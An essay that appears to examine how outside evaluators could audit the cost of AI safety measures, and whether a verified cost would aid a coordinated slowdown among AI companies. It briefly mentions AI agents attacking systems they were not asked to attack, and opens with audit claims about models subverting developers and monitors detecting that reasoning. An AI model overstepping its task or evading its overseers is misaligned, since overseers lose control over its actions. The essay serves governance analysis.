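
1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but no search could completely prove it. Apollo plans to publish two reports on these claims and to include in them the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

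Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule would be a greater obstacle in an audit of cost, because there may be no document showing what a team would have done with its chips if it hadn't been doing safety work, which would leave employees as the only source.

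In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that what companies say about safety is too vague to verify or disprove, so she doubts that verifying claims is the right place to start. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers can form their own view without trusting the investigators' judgement. Her objection applies to Amodei's statement that Anthropic has "given up revenue". But a company can make a claim about cost precise much more easily than a claim about losing control of AI. For example, it could make the checkable claim that a type of training lowers scores on specific tests by less than one point. Apollo's design may therefore suit claims about cost better than claims about risk.

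### From risk to cost

An evaluator can check that a company ran a promised safety test properly without learning what the test cost. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share evidence and conclusions about the risks of building its models. Evaluators' assignments at OpenAI are also about risk. Evaluators who fear a catastrophe may not want to measure cost, since companies could use a high figure to argue for doing less on safety.

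Evaluators could measure much of the development tax and the time tax with the access given at Anthropic. METR has already studied training compute and headcount there. It could probably determine how much of the six-week delay to pretraining was real if it had the old schedule, the chip bookings and the staff plan for the next stage. It would still have to decide which work counts as safety, as any auditor would.

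The performance tax is different, because even complete access to a company's records doesn't produce a model that the company never trained.

### An audit of one safety measure

The design below is a sketch, and neither METR nor Apollo has proposed it. It uses refusal training as the example because most of the published experiments were on it.

The company first makes a testable claim. It might say that refusal training lowers the model's score on permitted work by less than one point, takes less than 2 percent of the computing used after pretraining, and reduces the rate of harmful answers to below a stated level. The evaluator and the company agree on the tests and on whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Before training begins, they publish a digital commitment to a document recording the claim and these terms.

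The company then trains a matched pair of models, so that only the refusal training can explain a gap in their scores. Both start from a checkpoint saved just before that training. One gets the refusal data, and the other gets the same amount of ordinary instruction data. The rest of their training is identical. If the company mixes refusal data into several stages, the two models have to branch earlier, which takes more compute.

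The evaluator chooses some of the tests and keeps those secret, because the company might otherwise train on them, perhaps by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that evaluators need privacy to protect their unpublished tests, just as developers need it to protect their systems. The evaluator also does the elicitation, with equal effort and comparable harnesses for each version.

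Next the evaluator checks the company's account against the logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs. The logs should show that both branches got equal computing and that refusal training took as much as the company says. They should also show any extra runs. If a company trained five safe versions and submitted the best one, the tax would look too small, and the evaluator couldn't detect this from the test scores alone.

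The result should be a range, because two training runs with the same recipe don't produce equally good models. If each version is trained *k* times, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\frac{2\sigma_r^2}{k}}$$

where σ_q is the error from having a limited number of questions and σ_r is the typical variation between runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe version scores 1.5 points lower, σ_q is 0.5 points (which takes about 4,000 questions if the versions disagree on a tenth of them) and σ_r is 0.7. With one run of each version, the 95 percent interval goes from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 3.7. With three runs of each, it goes from about zero to a loss of 3. Asking ten times as many questions would help much less, because most of the error comes from the training.

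Finally, a second team tests the same pair with its own questions. Two teams have examined one model before: in 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes jointly evaluated a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and each ran independent tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). It would also help if one team did the same audit at several companies. METR has some experience of this, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

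Present access covers some of these steps better than others.

| Step | Could evaluators do it now? |
|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the tests | Yes, if a company is willing to make a precise claim about cost |
| Obtain a matched pair | Only partly. Anthropic lets some testers use models with and without harmlessness training, but the two may differ in other training |
| Choose tests and do the elicitation | Largely. OpenAI's terms allow independent tests on selected checkpoints. METR did not ask to try unreleased models for its assessment of Anthropic's pace |
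| Check the compute logs | Perhaps at Anthropic, where METR has studied training compute. OpenAI's description of access doesn't mention such logs |
| Publish a range | Yes, subject to redactions |
| Let a second team repeat it | Not yet. Both companies have several evaluators, but with different assignments |

### What would a second version cost?

The cost of a second version depends mostly on when in training it splits from the first. If the computing for a frontier model costs $1 billion and 5 percent of it comes after refusal training begins, one extra version would cost $50 million. Training each version three times would cost an extra $250 million, for five runs beyond the one safe version the company has to train anyway. Auditing the filtering of pretraining data would cost nearly $1 billion for a single extra version, because the company would have to restart training from the beginning.

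For comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion over five years, or at least $400 million a year between them. That could pay for a late branch or two, but the money is meant for building up evaluation in general. A company could save money by estimating the variation between runs on smaller models. Each run in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, for example, took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. But the variation may be different in larger models.

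Filters around a finished model are much easier to audit, because the company only has to switch them off. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models already form a pair of this kind, so they would be a sensible place to start. The audit would also take staff time. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace took about 27 person-weeks, and a first audit of cost might well take longer.

### Is METR independent enough?

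Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

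Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its assessments but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. METR also recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

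METR's November publications, which came out after Gyges wrote, are some evidence against the charge. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic had no need to point out that "roughly two" would have been more informative, or to open its report by stating how much Anthropic had redacted. But a friendly evaluator could criticise small things and overlook large ones, and the redactions make that hard to rule out. Stricter rules would only partly help. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, but such a rule doesn't cover friendships.

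The design of a cost audit can make up for some of this. METR would have less room to be lenient if it fixed the tests in advance and a second team was due to test the same models. A critic who distrusts METR could help choose that team, which might come from a government institute.

Gyges's point about staff is weaker here. METR tells the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, so METR can't supervise everything Anthropic does. But estimating the cost of one safety measure is a much smaller job. METR also said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can probably hire more people.

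Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its supervisors. Anthropic could also decline individual requests during METR's assessment, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. People would notice if Anthropic threw METR out, but a declined request may never become public, so evaluators should insist on the right to list the requests that a company turned down. A contract covering the whole audit would also stop a company from withdrawing halfway through because it disliked the early results. Neither measure could force a company to accept an audit. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence.

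### Trade secrets and an unsafeguarded model

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. An audit of a safety measure could publish less. Readers need the gap in scores, its range, and the share of computing that went to the measure, but they don't need the technical details. That falls short of the openness Cotra wants, and readers would have to trust the two teams. Redaction also can't hide the result itself, so if the audit finds that a safety measure lowers scores by four points, every rival learns roughly how much it could gain by leaving that measure out.

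The audit also requires a powerful model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Frontier companies already make such models to test for dangerous abilities, so the kind of risk isn't new, but each extra copy could be stolen or misused. The copy should stay on the company's own systems, without internet access, and the evaluators should use it there. METR (2026) describes two security incidents of its own that show why. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

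Deleting the unsafeguarded version soon after the tests would reduce the risk further, but a second team couldn't examine it later. The company could keep the earlier checkpoint and the training data and recreate it, which would cost $50 million each time in the example above. Having both teams test both versions in the same few weeks would be much cheaper.

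## Would a verified figure lead to a coordinated slowdown?

A verified figure for the alignment tax probably wouldn't bring about a slowdown by itself. If evaluators carried out the audit sketched above and every company accepted the result, the companies would know better which safety measures each could manage alone and which needed a joint rule. But whether they slowed down would also depend on how dangerous they thought their systems were and how much they trusted one another.

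### A game between two companies

Two companies each decide whether to do a piece of safety work or skip it. If only one skips it, that company takes business worth *t* from the other. Each company that skips it also causes harm *h* to both, for example through accidents that turn customers and governments against AI. The table shows what company A gets.

| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
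| A does the work | 0 | −*t* − *h* |
| A skips it | *t* − *h* | −2*h* |

Let *h* be 2 and *t* be 1. If B does the work, A gets 0 by doing it too and −1 by skipping it. If B skips the work, A gets −3 by doing it and −4 by skipping it. A and B are each better off doing the work whatever the other does, so neither needs an agreement.

If *t* rises to 5, A gets +3 by skipping while B is careful. If B skips, A loses 7 by being careful and only 4 by skipping too. Both companies therefore skip and end up with −4 each, when both could have had 0 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that both sides kept would leave each of them 4 better off.

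A higher tax therefore makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to keep. In this game, the value of an agreement jumps from 0 to 4 when *t* passes 2 and then stays at 4, while the reward for cheating, *t* − *h*, keeps growing as *t* rises.

Suppose these are monthly payoffs, and each company values a gain 5 percent less for every month it has to wait. Both skip for good once either discovers that the other has cheated. A company that can hide its cheating for *L* months gains by it if

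$$(t-h)\,(1-0.95^{L}) > 2h\times 0.95^{L}$$

It would have to stay hidden for about 17 months if *t* were 5, but for only four months if *t* were 20. A verified high tax would therefore be a reason to negotiate, but it would also mean that the agreement needed fast inspection.

The tax an auditor measures isn't quite *t*. How much business a developer loses from weaker performance depends, as Leike noted, on how easily customers can switch. Speed also matters. In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), safe developers have higher costs and move more slowly than careless ones. If the first to finish takes most of the market, a small difference in speed can decide the race, even when safe developers can easily afford the extra cost.

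Whether a company does the work depends on *h* as well as *t*. If *t* is 3, a company skips the work if it puts the harm at 2 and does it if it puts the harm at 4. The company counts only the harm to itself, so it can rationally skip work that the public would very much want it to do.

### When one careless company is enough

In the first game, each careless company adds its own share of the harm. Amodei wrote, more pessimistically, that "the defection of one company" would put the public at risk even if most of the others operated safely (as reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

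Let one careless company cause a harm of 4 to both, and let a second add nothing. With *t* at 1, company A's payoffs are now:

| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the work | 0 | −5 |
| A skips it | −3 | −4 |

A does best by copying B. If B does the safety work, A should too, but if B skips it, A's work no longer prevents the harm and only loses A business. Both companies may skip the work because each expects the other to, even though the tax is as low as before.

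How much trust A needs depends on the tax. If A thinks B will do the work with probability *p*, A should do it too when

$$p > \frac{t}{4}$$

When *t* is 1, A must be more than 25 percent confident in B, and when *t* is 3, more than 75 percent. Above 4, even complete confidence isn't enough. If a low tax were verified, A would therefore need less trust in B and would know that B had little to gain by cheating. But A still wouldn't know what B was doing. To find out, it would need something like the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, with permission to report on conduct.

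The same problem of trust arises in a more realistic model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of their top speed. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own technology advances at top speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does.

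Racing and moderate "pacing" are both stable, meaning neither firm gains by changing course alone, when

$$(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)\ \le\ \lambda\ \le\ (1-g)\,\alpha$$

Here λ is the constant disaster rate that would be as bad for a firm as the rising risk of a race. Both limits on λ can be read as time taxes. The lower limit is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down, and the upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing.

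If the danger is below the lower limit, both firms prefer to race, and only an outside authority could make them slow down. Above the upper limit, racing is no longer stable. An agreement matters most between the two limits, where both firms would prefer pacing but neither can get it by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a determined racer races because slowing down would earn it about 1.5 percent less.

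A verified time tax would help companies work out which of these situations they were in, if they also had an estimate of the danger. A verified *performance* tax would help much less. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete to arrive first. The labs race even though safety research costs them nothing, because it uses computing that would otherwise serve customers and the model leaves out customer revenue. When Gan makes every lab raise the share of computing it gives to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also raise the share they give to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

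Gan also compares restraint by one lab with a rule common to all three. If one lab cuts capability research to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three labs follow the same rule, it falls to 6 percent. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 percent starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule reduces the probability by 21 points instead of 69.

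### Can more information make a race worse?

Publishing the figure could even do harm. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled teams that can skimp on safety to build AI first. They were surprised to find that the danger rises as the teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

Suppose full safety work takes ten weeks and the company in second place does none. A leader that knows it is four weeks ahead can do at most four weeks of safety work and still win. A leader that doesn't know the size of its lead risks cutting safety work unnecessarily, or cutting too little to win.

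*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later qualified this. It found that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety when they discover they are close. Amodei estimates that the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that they are close.

A tax figure could have the same effects. Suppose two models score 71 and 70 on a test that customers care about, and an audit finds that a safety measure lowers each score by 2 points. The trailing company now knows it could take the lead by dropping the measure. If the scores were 80 and 70, dropping it wouldn't be enough. Some experimental evidence supports worrying about the trailing company. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose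 unsafe development more often than those ahead. Unsafe choices were frequent even when the maximum private risk was 90 percent.

Safety disclosures can also reveal how advanced a company is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a lab that can publish verified evidence of a danger. The evidence contains no performance figures, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. To show how quickly a company can respond to news of progress, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

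These invented numbers illustrate Ding's result. Publishing is worth 2.8 to a lab, before the expense of preparing the report. If the rival speeds up in response, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 2. Sixty percent of the labs with such evidence are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that the publisher is advanced. In the model, the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced labs publish less than half as often as the others because they have more to lose. A government subsidy that raises the value of publishing to 4.2 produces more warnings, but the rival then speeds up after three quarters of them.

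In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel to the public one makes rivals speed up less often after a public warning. This suggests giving the tax figure to evaluators or a regulator before giving it to competitors.

Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In their model, a firm's internal progress stays secret until it releases the result. A longer delay before release lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. At moderate levels of risk, pacing breaks down once this delay passes a certain length.

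The two findings are compatible because companies can do different things in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once how much safety to do, so information only helps it judge how much it can cut. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see, so they can use information to punish cheating. Before an agreement, companies are closer to the first situation, so a figure that everyone saw in 2026 could make the race slightly worse, even if the same figure would help enforce a slowdown in 2028.

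### What would trigger a slowdown?

Proposals for a slowdown differ in what would trigger it. The AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described one of the clearest in a 2023 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their scheme, developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause related work, and the other developers would be told and would pause similar work. They would all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, a shared auditor or a law.

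A reported danger triggers the scheme, which needs no estimate of the tax. The company that reports the danger falls less far behind because the others stop too, so the scheme reduces *t* in the game without anyone measuring it. This makes a common rule attractive to people who doubt that anyone can verify the tax, but the rule works only if the developers actually stop.

A conditional commitment takes effect only if a rival meets a stated condition. For example, two companies could each promise to delay for six weeks once an evaluator certifies that the other has made the same preparations. Anthropic's call in June for several labs to stop together was close to this idea. A company risks little by making such a promise, but if each waits for the other to be certified first, neither delay will begin.

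In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which can overlap. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He gave two reasons for acting now, both about danger or capability: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems they hadn't been asked to attack.

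His five principles for legislation, published in November, are more specific:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones.
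- Models that passed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security couldn't go ahead.

Parekh, citing a Reuters report, gives the proposed legal wait as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. The amount of progress lost is relevant to choosing the length of the wait, even though it isn't what triggers the wait. Under the earlier assumptions, where the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one raises it to 2.2 times, a wait of 60 to 90 days loses roughly 5 to 8 days of progress. If the new model instead raises it to 4 times, the wait loses 30 to 45 days. Legislators would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth to choose a sensible length.

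In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI, but the letter doesn't yet include a trigger for a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they aren't asking anyone to slow down now, only to make sure the option exists later. After the letter came out, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed defining pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, which would make capability the trigger.

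The White House accord has no trigger for slowing down either. According to Mascellino, its controls and audits apply whenever a company trains or deploys a frontier model, and cover risks such as cyberattacks and chemical threats. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race at all, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

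The US and China have agreed less. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline would be used after an accident or attack had happened. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

| Proposal or agreement | What sets it off | Does it use the cost of safety? |
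|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | A model fails a test for dangerous abilities | No |
| Conditional commitments | A rival's conduct | Only if the companies write it in |
| Amodei's three steps | Faster self-improvement and a serious incident | No |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | A significantly more capable model | No, though cost bears on its length |
| Amodei's pacing rule | Capability that outruns safety and security | No |
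| July staff letter | Not specified | No |
| White House accord | Training or deploying a frontier model, but it sets no speed | No |
| US–China hotline | An incident | No |

None of them uses the cost of safety as a trigger, but the cost does appear in the arguments for them. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his view that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage".

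There are good reasons not to base a slowdown's trigger on cost. If a rule required only cheap safety measures, companies would have a reason to exaggerate costs, and the rule would leave out the expensive measures, which are the ones companies can't adopt alone. A rule that applied only to expensive measures would cover those, but companies that wanted to bind their rivals would still have a reason to exaggerate. A trigger based on danger can also be manipulated, because a developer that wants to avoid a pause can hide a dangerous ability or test for it badly.

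Cost is more relevant to the details of an agreement than to the decision to make one. Negotiators could use a verified range to set the length of a wait, or to judge a company's request for an exemption. The EPA considered evidence about technology and cost in this way when carmakers asked to delay the exhaust limits. The limits themselves were adopted because of the danger from exhaust.

### Antitrust law, China and secrets

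US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit competition, and a pact to improve products more slowly could look like one. In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to ABC News. Both can be right, since a company can improve its own safety without asking its competitors, but an agreement among companies to slow development could still raise antitrust problems.

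Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" test, which considers benefits as well as harm to competition, to qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards. He would therefore separate rules about safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but says his model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. He also cites a law firm's warning about the White House accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

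A shared audit of safety costs could add to the problem, because antitrust authorities are wary of competitors sharing cost information. An evaluator could reduce the legal risk by collecting the figures and publishing only an industry-wide range, but that would hide differences between companies, such as those the EPA found between GM and Chrysler.

China is an obstacle because an agreement between American companies wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If those developers didn't slow down, a joint delay of six weeks would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. Amodei wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips, blocking Chinese access to data centres abroad and guarding model weights. He thinks the most feasible agreement with rival states is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and that joint testing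 of models before release would be harder. The tax is most relevant to a speed limit on self-improvement, which he considers harder still.

The remaining obstacle is that a company won't show its most sensitive systems to a rival or foreign government it doesn't trust, and that rival or government may not trust the company until it has seen them. An inspector can reduce the problem by examining the evidence and publishing only the conclusion. That may be enough between two American companies, but the US and China would each first have to accept an inspector or let in the other side's experts.

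### A test before the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US didn't ratify it for years, largely because of doubts that it could accurately measure the size of Soviet explosions. Seismic waves weaken more in some kinds of rock than in others, so explosions of different sizes in Nevada and Kazakhstan could produce the same reading. Some American officials thought the Soviets were breaking the limit, while many seismologists thought the geology explained the high readings.

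In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August to measure an American explosion, and American scientists went to the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan in September to measure a Soviet one. They used seismic instruments as well as the Americans' preferred method, which recorded how quickly the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

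AI developers could copy the order of events. Two companies could each pick an older model and one safety measure, agree on methods, and let an evaluator chosen by the other company measure the tax. Testing an old model would reveal fewer secrets than testing a new one. If the evaluators couldn't agree on the result, the companies would find out before an agreement depended on it. An American and a Chinese developer could try the same thing with open-weight models, which would reveal even less because their weights are already public.

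The precedent has limits. The two governments had already signed a treaty that set a numerical limit, so the experiment removed an objection to something they had agreed to in principle. The size of an explosion is also a physical quantity, while the tax depends on the choice of baseline and tests. Most important, the experiment measured what the treaty limited. Current proposals would limit AI by its capability or danger, so a joint trial that measured only the tax would leave their main verification problem unsolved. A trial that also measured capability would be more useful, and the evaluators would already have access to the models.

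### Does the tax matter at all?

Some people think that danger alone should decide whether to slow down. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told the Associated Press that the public tolerates significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes. If an aircraft has a fault that could bring it down, regulators ground the aircraft without first considering the cost to the airline. The game partly supports this view. If *h* is 100, both companies behave the same way whether *t* is 5 or 50, so money spent on measuring *t* more precisely is wasted.

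In many cases, the danger is also more uncertain than the cost. Gan uses probabilities of catastrophe of 75 and 25 percent, and cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. These numbers don't all describe the same event, but a company that believed the lowest could reasonably act very differently from one that believed the highest. Better evidence about the danger would probably do more to bring about a slowdown than a better estimate of the tax.

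Still, a credible low figure could help people who disagree about the danger agree on what to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint delay would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, if one was coming. A delay that cost $50 billion would be worthwhile only to someone who put the probability of catastrophe above 5 percent. At $5 billion, a probability above 0.5 percent would be enough, and many more sceptics would accept the delay.

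Others think that a pause is infeasible whatever the tax. Amodei believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that stopping would give up great benefits. A pause also faces domestic obstacles. Trump has pushed back on new safety rules, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation that Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans might work with Democrats. An audit wouldn't change much of this, because a president who rejects regulation in principle would reject it regardless of its cost.

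*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that rivals are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country may be better off holding back. If so, a slowdown is more feasible than Amodei thinks, and the tax matters less because skipping safety gives less of an advantage than it seems to.

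The infeasibility objection is strongest against a full stop. Amodei himself supports a milder slowdown, partly on the grounds that it would give up little advantage. A verified cost figure could strengthen or weaken that claim. If the figure were high, supporters of a mild slowdown would have to argue from the danger of AI, as supporters of a pause already do.
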